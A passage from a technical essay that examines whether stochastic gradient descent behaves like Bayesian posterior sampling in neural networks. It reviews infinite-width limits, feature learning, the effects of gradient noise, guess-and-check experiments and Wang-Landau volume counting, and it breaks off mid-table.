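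Mingard and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that the NTK's infinitesimal learning rate may be responsible. They also note that the NTK samples were heavily concentrated on one function with two errors, which left little probability for the others. The comparison is hard to interpret because, by He and colleagues' theorem, the outputs of wide networks trained on all layers should vary at least as much as the NNGP's, so one might expect the NTK to produce a wider range of functions. The two results are compatible, since a label changes only when an output crosses zero, and that depends on the mean as well as the variance.

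The real networks also differed from the theory in their width, which was only about a thousand neurons per layer, and in when training stopped. Training ended at zero classification error, whereas the NTK formula above assumes that it continues until the outputs equal their targets. Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation gets worse as the dataset grows unless the network grows too. But the approximation closely tracked a convolutional network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so a width of about a thousand is not always too small.

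### Do real networks learn something the wide limit leaves out?

Neither limit includes feature learning, the change during training in what a network's hidden layers represent. A network trained on photographs might develop a neuron that responds to cars, which later layers can use. In the NTK limit the hidden activations barely change during training, and under the NNGP posterior the hidden weights keep their prior distribution. An infinitely wide network of either kind can still recognise cars, but only by adding up a vast number of random features.

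Critics of the sampling claim argue that the NNGP is the wrong limit for real networks because its features stay fixed. They stay fixed because of how the weights scale with width, and other scalings are possible. In 2020 Yang and Hu described one, μP, under which SGD changes the features of even an infinitely wide network. The critics say that if real networks fit their data by developing features, they probably favour different functions from a model whose features are fixed. For example, a sum of random features that detects cars in the training images may fail on new images where a real car detector would work. This last step is an intuition about generalisation and does not follow from the limits.

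Defenders reply that the NNGP is only a tool for measuring volume, and that it can estimate a finite network's P_B well without representing the hidden layers. They also suggest that networks learn features because they are too narrow to fit the data without them, and that features do not in themselves improve generalisation. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains about 200,000 numbers, and the layers of a typical image network are at least a hundred times narrower than that. Random layers that narrow might not preserve enough information to fit the data, but sufficiently wide ones would.

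To support this, defenders argue that we can draw the hidden layers at random, freeze them, draw only the last layer at random, and still get the exact posterior. This is correct if we discard the hidden layers along with the last layer whenever the network fails to fit, since the procedure is then guess-and-check. But discarding the failures changes the distribution of the hidden layers we keep.

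Suppose 1 percent of random hidden layers contain a useful feature, and with them a random last layer fits the data once in a thousand draws. With the other 99 percent, it fits once in a billion draws. If we draw all the layers at random and keep only the networks that fit, about 99.99 percent of them will have the useful feature. If we instead draw the hidden layers once and redraw only the last layer until the network fits, the result will lack the feature 99 percent of the time. The two procedures give the same results in the NNGP limit, because all random hidden layers are equally good there.

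So the defenders are right that posterior sampling is compatible with learned features. But this does not support their suggestion that features don't affect generalisation, because in a finite network the posterior gives more probability to some features than to others.

### How a posterior can learn features

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, work out this effect for a network with one hidden layer. Mingard and Louis, who helped develop the sampling claim, are among the co-authors. They write the network as

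f(x) = N^(−γ) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

where N is the number of hidden neurons, φ is the activation function, and wᵢ and aᵢ are the weights into and out of neuron i. With γ = 1/2 and infinite N, each neuron contributes so little to the output that the data exert no pull on its input weights, which keep their prior distribution. With finite N, the data do pull on them. The prior favours weights that point in random directions, and the data favour weights that line up with the target.

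The balance between the two shifts suddenly as the training set grows. Göring and colleagues trained 512-neuron networks on sparse parity, a task in which the label depends on a few of the input's bits and the network must learn which ones. They used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of gradient descent with added Gaussian noise that samples from the posterior if it runs for long enough with small enough steps. With 100 training examples, the neurons showed almost no alignment with the target. With 1,000, a few aligned strongly and most stayed unspecialised. The NNGP has no such threshold and improves gradually.

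Their simplest theory treats each neuron as responding only to the average behaviour of the others. It roughly predicts when features appear, but it badly underestimates how much they help. The researchers attribute the shortfall to feedback between neurons. Neurons that start slightly better aligned receive larger updates, which reduce the remaining error and so weaken the signal to the others. When the researchers let the theory adjust the prior variance of the weights separately for each input, so that it could amplify the relevant bits, its predictions closely matched the measured test error.

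On sparse parity, networks sampled from the posterior generalised much better once they had learned features, and the NNGP would have given a poor estimate of P_B. This is evidence that learning features does more than make up for a lack of width.

Infinitely wide networks can also learn features. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives the posterior for these networks under μP scaling. The prior variance of the output weights shrinks like 1/N² instead of 1/N, so a random network's output is close to zero and the network can fit the data only if many neurons shift the output in the same direction. The assumed label noise also shrinks as the network grows, which keeps the data's influence comparable to the prior's. The hidden representations under the posterior then differ from those under the prior at any width. In experiments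 with SGLD, the measured representations came closer to the theory's predictions as the networks got wider.

Feature learning in a trained network therefore does not by itself refute the claim that SGD samples from the posterior, but it does count against using the NNGP to calculate that posterior. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers, so they tested the claim where features probably matter least.

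Both theories of feature learning also describe SGLD, which is designed to sample from the posterior. Bauer and colleagues call it a naive approximation of SGD, because it replaces the fluctuations between batches with independent noise. Networks trained by ordinary SGD may learn different features, or learn the same ones at different rates.

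## Does the noise in SGD turn it into a Bayesian sampler?

Gradient descent becomes a sampler for the posterior if we add the right amount of Gaussian noise to every step. Ordinary SGD already has noise, because each batch gives a slightly different estimate of the gradient. If this noise also made SGD sample from the posterior, we could explain why P_SGD matches P_B without assuming infinitely wide networks or guessing about basins of attraction. Batch noise spreads the weights around a minimum of the loss, but the resulting distribution usually has a different shape from the posterior, and most of the theory describes training runs far longer than real ones.

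### Modelling SGD as continuous motion

Let L(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, h the learning rate and B the batch size. One step of SGD is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − h(∇L(θ_t) + e_t)

where e_t is the error in the batch's estimate of the gradient. If the gradients of individual examples have covariance C(θ), then e_t has mean zero and covariance C(θ)/B. Since e_t is an average over many examples, the central limit theorem suggests that it is roughly Gaussian. For small steps, we can then approximate SGD with a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous motion with random disturbances:

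dθ = −∇L(θ) dτ + √(h/B) C(θ)^(1/2) dW

Each SGD step advances time by the learning rate h, and dW is Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. The learning rate and batch size B appear only as the ratio h/B, so doubling both should leave the motion unchanged as long as the steps stay small.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) briefly checks the Gaussian assumption. Smith and Le picked one weight at random in an untrained network and plotted its gradient for individual MNIST images. The distribution had two peaks, but after averaging over batches of 30 images it had one slightly skewed peak. They warn that the approximation can fail if a few examples have extremely large gradients.

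Langevin dynamics is the special case in which the noise has the same strength everywhere and in every direction:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dτ + √(2T) dW

The constant T is the temperature. Let ρ(θ) be the probability density of the weights. The gradient carries probability downhill, with a flow of −ρ∇L, and the noise carries it out of crowded regions, with a flow of −T∇ρ. These two flows cancel everywhere if

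ρ(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T)

This is the stationary distribution: once the weights follow it, further training leaves it unchanged.

The posterior over weights has the same form. If L is the average negative log-likelihood minus 1/n times the log-prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(θ)), so Langevin dynamics at a temperature of 1/n samples from it. A Gaussian prior appears in this L as weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If C were σ² times the identity matrix everywhere, SGD would be Langevin dynamics with an effective temperature of hσ²/(2B).

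A long enough Langevin run at the right temperature ends in each valley of the loss with probability proportional to the valley's posterior mass. Smith and Le use this to explain why noise might help generalisation. If two valleys are equally deep, the broader one has more mass, and a network there doesn't need finely tuned weights to fit the data.

To test the idea, they trained a network with 800 hidden neurons on 1,000 MNIST images and varied the batch size. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size. This best size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as expected if the network generalises best at one particular noise level. For larger training sets, it also grew in proportion to the number of training examples, n.

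These results are good evidence that the noise level affects what SGD learns, but weak evidence that SGD samples from the posterior, because noise of almost any shape would give the same proportionality if h/B determined its strength. Smith and Le also found that weight decay greatly reduced the advantage of small batches. They say that batch noise varies with direction and position in weight space, and they rely on an empirical similarity between its effects and those of Langevin noise.

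### The spread of the weights around one minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated the stationary distribution near a single minimum without assuming equal noise. They make four assumptions:

- The batch noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance C is constant near the minimum.
- The steps are small enough for the differential equation to hold.
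- The loss is a quadratic bowl that curves upward in every direction.

SGD with a constant learning rate then settles into a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum. Its covariance Σ satisfies

AΣ + ΣA = (h/B) C

where A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

The result is easy to derive for a single weight. Let the loss be aθ²/2, where a is the curvature. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ha, which reduces its variance by about 2ha times the current variance, and adds noise with variance h²C/B. The variance stops changing when the reduction equals the added noise. SGD's stationary variance is therefore hC/(2Ba), while the posterior's is 1/(na).

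If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the model's predicted probabilities match the data, the variance of the per-example gradients equals the average curvature, by a standard identity in statistics. Near a good fit, we can therefore set C ≈ a. The curvature then cancels, so SGD has the same variance, h/(2B), in every direction.

The table gives the variances for n = 50,000, B = 128 and h = 0.1.

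| Curvature a | SGD variance | Posterior variance | SGD ÷ posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 | 20 |
| 0.051 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

SGD spreads more widely than the posterior in steep directions and less widely in flat ones. The two match only where the curvature equals 2B/(hn).

Changing the learning rate cannot fix this, because it scales the variance in every direction equally. Mandt and colleagues derive the learning rate that brings the stationary distribution as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a model with two weights, one with a curvature of 1 and the other with a curvature of 0.001, their formula gives a learning rate of about 0.01. SGD's variance is then twice the posterior's in the steep direction and a five-hundredth of it in the flat one. This divergence heavily penalises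 a distribution that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so minimising it keeps the variance close to the posterior's in the steep direction, even though this makes it far too small in the flat one.

They also show that, under the four assumptions, SGD samples from the exact posterior if we multiply each gradient by (2B/n)C⁻¹ before taking the step. In the example, this amounts to a learning rate of about 0.005 in the steep direction and 5 in the flat one. The matrix C has as many rows and columns as the network has weights, so the method is impractical for large networks. Optimisers like Adagrad divide each weight's gradient by the square root of its noise variance. With C = a, that would make the variance of the weights proportional to 1/√a, which is closer to the posterior's 1/a than plain SGD's constant variance.

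Mandt and colleagues found that their formula predicted the spread of SGD's weights well in linear regression. They proposed tuning SGD to do Bayesian inference with little computation, mainly for ordinary statistical models. If a neural network is trained without tuning SGD for this purpose, the same formula gives reason to expect that the spread of its weights won't match the Bayesian posterior.

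The formula also holds only if the noise persists at the minimum. If a network fits every target exactly under squared loss, each example's gradient is zero, so SGD stops moving. This happens in the linear models from the previous section, where SGD gave exact posterior samples but all the randomness came from the starting weights. A match between SGD and the posterior therefore doesn't prove that batch noise produced it.

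### Unequal noise and circulating currents

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, measured the covariance of the gradient noise in small image networks. Its rank was between 0.3 and 2 percent of the number of weights, so most directions had almost no noise. The size of the noise also varied widely among the remaining directions. This makes it very different from Langevin noise, which is equally large in every direction. The covariance barely changed between 20 percent of the way through training and the end, which supports Mandt and colleagues' assumption of constant noise.

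To describe the result, Chaudhari and Soatto write the stationary distribution as exp(−Φ(θ)/T), with T = h/(2B). They prove that training lowers the quantity

F(ρ) = average of Φ under ρ − T × entropy of ρ

Physicists call such a quantity a free energy. The first term draws the weights towards places where Φ is low, and the second spreads them out, more strongly at higher temperatures. Bayesian inference balances fit against volume in the same way, but the researchers define Φ from the stationary distribution itself, so the formula alone puts little constraint on where SGD goes. Their more informative result is a proof that Φ equals the loss only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point. With any other noise, SGD balances entropy against a function other than the loss.

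Φ can have a very different shape from the loss. By the one-weight formula, if C = a in every direction, SGD has the same variance in every direction, so Φ is a round bowl even if the loss is a long, narrow valley.

Unequal noise can also keep the weights circulating. For example, batch noise might always push two weights up or down together, while the loss pulls the first back much faster than the second. After a push from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the first weight returns quickly, taking the pair to (0, 1), and the second then returns more slowly, completing a triangle. A push to (−1, −1) produces another triangle with the same direction of rotation, so the motion doesn't average out. Langevin dynamics has no such circulation, because in the long run every path is as likely as its reverse.

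Chaudhari and Soatto overstate the case when they say that circulation follows whenever the noise is unequal across directions. In a quadratic bowl, circulation requires the noise and the curvature to have different principal directions. If the noise variance C equals the curvature a in each of the bowl's principal directions, the noise can be highly unequal without causing any circulation.

They looked for loops by training a small network for 100,000 passes on MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. After the first 1,000 passes, which they discarded, the weights' movement had slow periodic components, and their positions stayed correlated over very long times. This is indirect evidence for loops, because slow drift along flat directions would also produce long correlations. It is better evidence that the weights weren't simply jittering at random around a minimum.

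Huang and Deng (2026) treat the problem as general in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. They write that training need not have an equilibrium distribution of the form exp(−loss/temperature), because batch noise is uneven and depends on the weights and the data.

### Noise along directions that don't change the function

The difference between batch noise and Langevin noise is especially clear in models with symmetries. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) studies models whose weights can be rescaled without changing the function, as in ReLU networks. The simplest example is f(x) = uwx, which has two weights, u and w. All pairs with the same product uw compute the same function, so the loss is lowest along a whole curve of weight settings.

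Let g be the derivative of a batch's loss with respect to the product uw. By the chain rule, one SGD step changes u by −hgw and w by −hgu. Multiplying out the squares gives

new (u² − w²) = (1 − h²g²) × old (u² − w²)

At the bottom of the valley, g averages to zero over batches but g² does not. With a small learning rate, every noisy step therefore reduces the imbalance between the two weights, until |u| = |w|. Lowering the learning rate slows this process but doesn't change where it ends. Gradient descent on the whole dataset, with very small steps, preserves the imbalance. Langevin noise moves the weights ever further along the valley unless a prior confines them.

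The posterior spreads over the whole valley, as far as the prior allows, while SGD collapses onto the valley's balanced points, so SGD is a very poor sampler of weights here. But every point in the valley computes the same function, so this failure alone does not change the distribution over functions.

Ziyin and colleagues also solve for the stationary distribution of SGD on a family of linear networks of any depth. Unlike shallow networks in this family, deep ones can change behaviour abruptly and fail to explore all the available solutions. Some departures from Bayesian inference could therefore affect functions as well as weights.

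### Which minimum does SGD prefer in the long run?

Real networks have many minima, and the probability of a function depends on how often training ends near each of them. In *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) derive these frequencies from SGD's discrete steps, without the differential equation. For a small enough learning rate h, the share of time that SGD spends near minimum i is roughly proportional to exp(−E_i/h). E_i, which they call the minimum's energy, measures how unlikely the noise must be for SGD to reach that minimum from the others by the easiest routes.

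If the error in each batch's gradient is Gaussian with the same variance s² in every direction and at every point, then E_i = 2L_i/s², where L_i is the loss at the minimum. This is the Langevin result with a temperature of hs²/2. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ², then s² = σ²/B and the temperature is hσ²/(2B), as before.

With other kinds of noise, the energy depends on more than the loss. SGD may quickly leave a deep minimum where the noise is strong and stay longer in a shallower one where it is weak. It can then spend nearly all its time near a minimum that does not have the lowest loss. Azizian and colleagues examine noise whose variance rises in proportion to the loss, as observed in earlier experiments on deep networks. Their bound depends directly on the flatness of a minimum but only through a logarithm on its depth, so flatness matters more.

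This resembles the Bayesian preference for broad valleys, but the posterior favours a broad valley because it contains more weight settings, while SGD favours a flat, low-noise valley because it is slow to escape. The theorem does not imply that the two preferences are equally strong.

Azizian and colleagues' theorem assumes some noise in every direction at every point. Chaudhari and Soatto measured almost none in most directions in real networks, and a network that fits its targets exactly has none at all. The theorem therefore does not cover the case that most interests people who study the sampling claim, in which many different functions fit the training data perfectly.

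### "Almost Bayesian"

A neural network's loss is almost completely flat in many directions, so Mandt and colleagues' quadratic bowl describes it poorly. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) replaces the bowl with a description from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

Their main tool is the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights that are near a minimum with the lowest possible loss and whose loss is within ε of that lowest value. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a small λ means many nearby settings are almost as good as the minimum. For a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, λ = d/2. If the loss is w₁² and does not depend on a second weight w₂, λ is 1/2 instead of 1. For the loss w⁴, which is very flat at the bottom, λ is 1/4.

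Estimates of λ for real networks are far below d/2. Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimated λ at 32 for a small language model with a nominal million weights and 39 for one with 33 million. In a quadratic bowl, λ would be about half a million for the smaller model.

They then compare SGD late in training to a liquid seeping through porous soil. The coefficient λ describes how much space the soil contains. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly the liquid spreads into that space. The researchers combine the two into a temperature,

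D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

where ξ is the distance scale at which they measure the movement. Within a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive a stationary distribution proportional to exp(−L(θ)/D). Apart from the prior, this is a tempered posterior, which is a posterior with the likelihood raised to a power. They interpret the power as a correction for which regions SGD can reach. In their view, this explains why Mingard and colleagues found SGD to be nearly Bayesian.

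I have doubts about one step in the derivation.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker begin with noise proportional to the curvature, then replace it with noise of equal strength in all directions. They justify this by proving that the difference becomes arbitrarily small with a low enough learning rate or large enough batches. But the noise itself shrinks at the same rate, so with curvatures of 1 and 0.001 it remains a thousand times stronger in the steep direction at any learning rate. Mandt and colleagues' formula then gives equal variances in the two directions, whereas exp(−L/D) gives a thousand times more variance in the flat one.

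The experiments test some parts of the theory better than others. The researchers measured how far the weights travel during long training in language and image networks, and a power law fitted the distances very well. They calculated d_s from the slope of that fit, so the result supports the power law more than the formula for D. They also checked the prediction that d_s never exceeds λ, which, given how they calculated d_s, amounts to checking that the weights spread no faster than in ordinary diffusion.

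They compared SGD with the posterior itself only on a toy problem, training small networks to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. They trained many networks, used SGLD to approximate the posterior, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After the correction, the two distributions were nearly identical, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009.

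However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ = 0.5 by checking which values made the theory fit SGD's results. With ξ below 1, the formula gives regions with a small λ a lower temperature, but the researchers say these regions should have a higher one, which requires ξ above 1. The derivation also applies within a region of constant λ, while the experiment compares frequencies across clusters. The fit is encouraging, but it covers one small problem, and a test on new data with ξ fixed in advance would be much more convincing.

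### Does training last long enough?

A stationary distribution predicts the outcome of training only if training runs long enough to reach it. In a quadratic bowl, the effect of SGD's starting position takes about 1/(ha) steps to fade in a direction with curvature a, where h is the learning rate. With h = 0.1, that is 10 steps for a = 1 and 10,000 steps for a = 0.001. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, 10,000 steps are about 26 passes through the data. For a = 0.00001, it takes about 2,600 passes. In a completely flat direction without noise, SGD stays at its starting position.

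Moving between minima can take far longer. In Azizian and colleagues' theory, the probability of crossing from one minimum to another falls exponentially with B/h, where B measures how difficult the crossing is and h is the learning rate. If B = 1, the probability is roughly one in 22,000 at h = 0.1 and one in 10^43 at h = 0.01. The theory is most accurate when h is small, but that is also when SGD takes longest to behave as the theory predicts.

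The differential equation has a similar weakness. Azizian and colleagues explain that its error in tracking SGD vanishes as h goes to zero, but only over a fixed length of time. The time the equation needs to reach its stationary distribution grows exponentially as h shrinks. The equation can therefore describe SGD accurately over a few passes but be useless for predicting its long-run distribution across minima.

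Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that practitioners train deep networks for only a few passes over the data. They suggest that SGD may still reach its stationary distribution quickly under typical conditions, and cite a convergence result for SGLD. Azizian and colleagues object that this result does not carry over to SGD, because its error bounds become meaningless when the noise is as weak as SGD's.

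Hennick and De Baerdemacker's measurements also suggest that SGD explores very little in some networks. In two of their image networks, the distance the weights travelled grew as the number of steps to the power 0.004. At that rate, training for a thousand times as long would move them only about 3 percent further. The learning rate was low by that stage, as it often is late in training. Azizian and colleagues note that if the learning rate falls towards zero, SGD's final distribution depends strongly on where it started, and they know of no results that describe that distribution.

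The prior gives another reason to doubt that stationarity explains the agreement in Mingard and colleagues' experiments. A unique stationary distribution doesn't depend on the starting weights, so once a run has reached it, the prior can only come from weight decay in the loss, and without weight decay the prior is flat. Mingard and colleagues instead based their prior on the distribution of the starting weights, and they stopped training as soon as the network made no errors. If that prior predicts the results of training, the likelier reason is that the results still depend on the starting weights.

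### From weights to functions

Most experiments on the sampling claim define a function as a list of labels for a fixed set of inputs. Small movements around one minimum often leave all of those labels unchanged, so SGD's variance could be 20 times too large in one direction and 50 times too small in another without affecting the function. We would also learn almost nothing about P_SGD(f|S) from a perfect match around one minimum, because P_SGD(f|S) depends on how often training ends in each region.

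An error in temperature matters much more when we compare regions. Suppose SGD sampled from exp(−L/T), and two regions had equally low loss but learning coefficients λ of 10 and 15. Ignoring constant factors, the probability of each region is proportional to T^λ. At the posterior's temperature of 1/50,000, the region with the smaller coefficient would be about 3 × 10^23 times as probable as the other. If SGD's temperature were 20 times too high, the ratio would be about 10^17. The same region would be more probable under both SGD and the posterior, but the odds would differ by a factor of about three million.

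That calculation uses a posterior with a graded likelihood, which is higher when a network fits the data more closely or more confidently. The likelihood in P_B(f|S) is either 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so this posterior is the same at every temperature. A wrong effective temperature is therefore not in itself evidence against P_SGD ≈ P_B. A correct one would not establish it either, because SGD would still have to reach each function that fits the data in proportion to its prior volume, and none of these results about noise shows that it does.

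## Do networks generalise when weights are drawn at random until they fit?

Guess-and-check tests the sampling claim more directly than any theory of batch noise can. It draws random weights until a network fits the training set, so no optimiser can favour one function over another. It also works on the finite network, so the experimenter doesn't need a Gaussian process to estimate the posterior. If SGD networks with the same architecture and training data do better on new images than guess-and-check networks, the optimiser must be responsible.

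Well-tuned SGD generalises much better than drawing weights at random until they fit, on training sets small enough for this test. The gap narrows as the training set grows, but nobody has measured it at the sizes practitioners use.

### What each extra example costs

Guess-and-check needs 1/P(S) draws on average, where P(S) is the probability that a randomly drawn network fits the training set S. If random networks gave each image one of K labels independently and with equal probability, fitting n examples would take K^n draws on average. That is about 65,000 draws for 16 examples in two classes, 4.3 billion for 32 examples in two classes, and 10^16 for 16 examples in ten classes.

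When weights are drawn at random until a network fits the training data, the expected number of draws grows more slowly if the networks generalise well. Suppose a share q of the networks that fit the first n examples also label the next one correctly. Adding that example multiplies the expected number of draws by 1/q. On average, q is the accuracy of these networks on new data. The number of draws still grows exponentially, and at 90 percent accuracy another 600 examples multiply it by about 10^27. With ten classes, accuracy starts near 10 percent, so each of the first few examples multiplies the number of draws by nearly ten.

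Very small training sets can be harder to fit than you would expect from the die analogy. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, note that random networks tend to give every image the same label, which never fits a training set with two classes. For these reasons, experimenters have mostly used guess-and-check on two-class problems with a few dozen images at most.

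### The dispute over small training sets

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, argued that generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser. They tried guess-and-check and several other methods that use no gradients, and found that with few training examples these methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They proposed the volume hypothesis as the explanation.

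The slides for their conference talk extend the comparison to ten classes and up to 1,000 training examples, but they use gradient-free search methods instead of guess-and-check. Those methods move through weight space by trial and error, so their results aren't posterior samples and provide little evidence about P_B.

Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check experiments and traced the agreement between SGD and guess-and-check to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. In the main test, they trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on eight images of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8 percent. With Kaiming initialisation, which scales each layer's starting weights to suit its size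 and is standard for ReLU networks, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 percent, but guess-and-check did not improve.

A network with large starting weights produces large outputs, so its cross-entropy loss and gradient are close to zero as soon as it classifies all 16 images correctly. SGD then almost stops, often while some training images are still very close to the boundary between the classes. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant in a ReLU network without biases multiplies the outputs by the same constant and doesn't change the predicted class.

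Changing the scale of the weights barely affects the posterior over functions, P_B, but it cut SGD's error from 16.4 to 3.7 percent. SGD's distribution over functions, P_SGD, therefore cannot match P_B at both scales, which counts against the claim that SGD approximately samples from the posterior. In this experiment, the average accuracies of the two distributions matched only at the scale where SGD trained badly.

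Longer training explains only part of the accuracy gap between SGD and guess-and-check. Peleg and Hein ran SGD for 60 passes through the data, whereas Mingard and colleagues stopped at zero training error. But even after a single pass with Kaiming initialisation, the SGD networks were more accurate on average than those from guess-and-check.

Peleg and Hein also trained 500 guess-and-check networks with SGD. The networks already fitted the training images, but SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5 to 95 percent. Training under cross-entropy therefore moves exact posterior samples towards functions that are less likely under the posterior.

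### Width, depth and the choice of loss scale

Chiang and colleagues had also compared networks with similar training losses. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits its data shrinks the raw loss, so they computed the loss after dividing the network's output by the product of its layers' norms. A layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. At the same normalised loss, wider guess-and-check networks were more accurate, which suggested that widening a network enlarges the volume of good solutions.

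Peleg and Hein reproduced the pattern, then reversed it by changing the normalisation. Instead of the product of the norms, they divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, measured over the training and test images. This better estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary. The product of the norms overestimates the slope by an amount that depends on the architecture, so two networks of different widths can have the same normalised loss but very different margins. With the new normalisation, accuracy at a fixed loss fell as the networks got wider. Because the answer depends on the normalisation, they based their main conclusions on plain average test accuracy.

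On that measure, SGD improved with width in LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Guess-and-check stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The probability that random weights fit the training set also hardly changed with width. SGD's advantage was therefore largest in wide networks. Its margins also grew with width.

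Adding layers, by contrast, always hurt guess-and-check, and it either hurt SGD or made no difference. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture because it affects both methods. They don't claim that depth hurts with larger training sets. Their main comparisons used at most 32 images, although a check with 128 images of 0s and 7s gave consistent results.

Narrow networks also have weight settings that generalise well, which complicates the idea that wide networks contain better solutions. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest networks (269 weights for the MNIST LeNet) on 400 images, the networks generalised well and still fitted the data perfectly. SGD did not find such settings when it had only a few images to train on.

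### Estimating volume without guessing

Physicists often need to know how many states of a system have a given energy when there are too many states to list. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, illustrate the problem with a single artificial neuron that has 100 weights, each either −1 or 1. Checking all 2^100 possible settings at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate how many settings give each level of training error. Testing the volume hypothesis requires counting settings by test accuracy as well.

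Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, tested this on very small networks with continuous weights. The networks had to separate two spiral arms in the plane, using 20 training points from each. Zhang trained networks with the Adam optimiser on the whole training set at once and compared them with the average network in weight space at the same training loss. Across eight set-ups, the trained networks scored 71 to 78 percent on new points, and the average network scored 83 to 87 percent. Random sampling beat training by 9 to 12 points in every set-up.

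The effects of depth and width were also nearly the opposite of those in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Among networks that fitted all 40 points, typical accuracy rose with depth and fell with width. Zhang called the result for width counter-intuitive and did not explain it.

Larger networks require a faster method. Zhang proposed molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as moving particles and guides the search with the gradient of the loss, used as a force, instead of blind trial moves. In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to several classification and regression problems. Pakman and colleagues report their finding that, in many models, the most common test performance among networks with low training loss was similar to or better than that of highly optimised SGD. In one example, the typical network's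 advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein, but Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, and set out to measure volumes for training sets of sizes in between.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm step by step

Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights were either −1 or 1, so volume could be measured by counting weight settings. Their base network had 75,958 weights and therefore about 10^22,866 possible settings. They wanted to find g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. Among settings that fit every training image, the value of Q with the largest g gives the test accuracy that guess-and-check would almost always produce.

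Suppose one level of test accuracy contains a million times as many networks as the level next to it. A random walk that flips weights and accepts every move will spend nearly all its time at the crowded level. If the walk accepts moves from the sparse level to the crowded one only once in a million attempts, it will spend equal time at both. The right acceptance rates therefore reveal the ratio between the counts. Nobody knows these rates in advance, so the algorithm adjusts them until the walk visits all levels about equally often:

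1. Set g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set a visit counter H to 0 for every pair, and set the correction factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights. Pakman and colleagues flipped between three and nine, which led the walk to accept about 40 percent of the proposed moves.
3. Run the new network on all the training and test images to find its pair (A′, Q′).
4. Accept the move with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise keep the old weights.
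5. Multiply g by f for whichever pair the walk now occupies, and add 1 to that pair's counter. This makes the walk less likely to return there.
6. When the visits are nearly even, for example when every pair has at least 80 percent of the average number, reset the counters and replace f with its square root.
7. Stop when f is so close to 1 that further corrections hardly matter. Pakman and colleagues stopped when log f had fallen from 1 to 2^−17.

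If the current pair has log g = 5 and the proposed one has log g = 3, the walk always accepts the move. It accepts the reverse move with probability e^−2, or about 14 percent. The test labels are used only to sort the networks into levels, and no network learns from them.

A single walk would still take too long. Pakman and colleagues restricted the search to networks with at most five training errors, grouped the test scores into bins of ten images, and looked only at a 10-point range of test accuracy around the peak. They divided this range into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and occasionally let neighbouring walks swap networks. They joined the curves from each window where the windows overlapped. The longest run took 645 hours (nearly four weeks), with about 970 million steps per walk.

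Guess-and-check could not have done this. With 30 images in ten classes, the base network reached only 28.5 percent accuracy under random sampling. By the rule above for the number of draws, fitting those images would take at least about 10^16 draws.

### How the gap changes with more data

Pakman and colleagues compared random sampling with gradient training on 30, 300 and 600 images, divided equally among ten classes. The deeper network has a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many neurons in its hidden layer. These are the test accuracies on MNIST, in percent:

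| Training images | Network | Random sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 46.2 | 55.2 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 58.0 | 59.5 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
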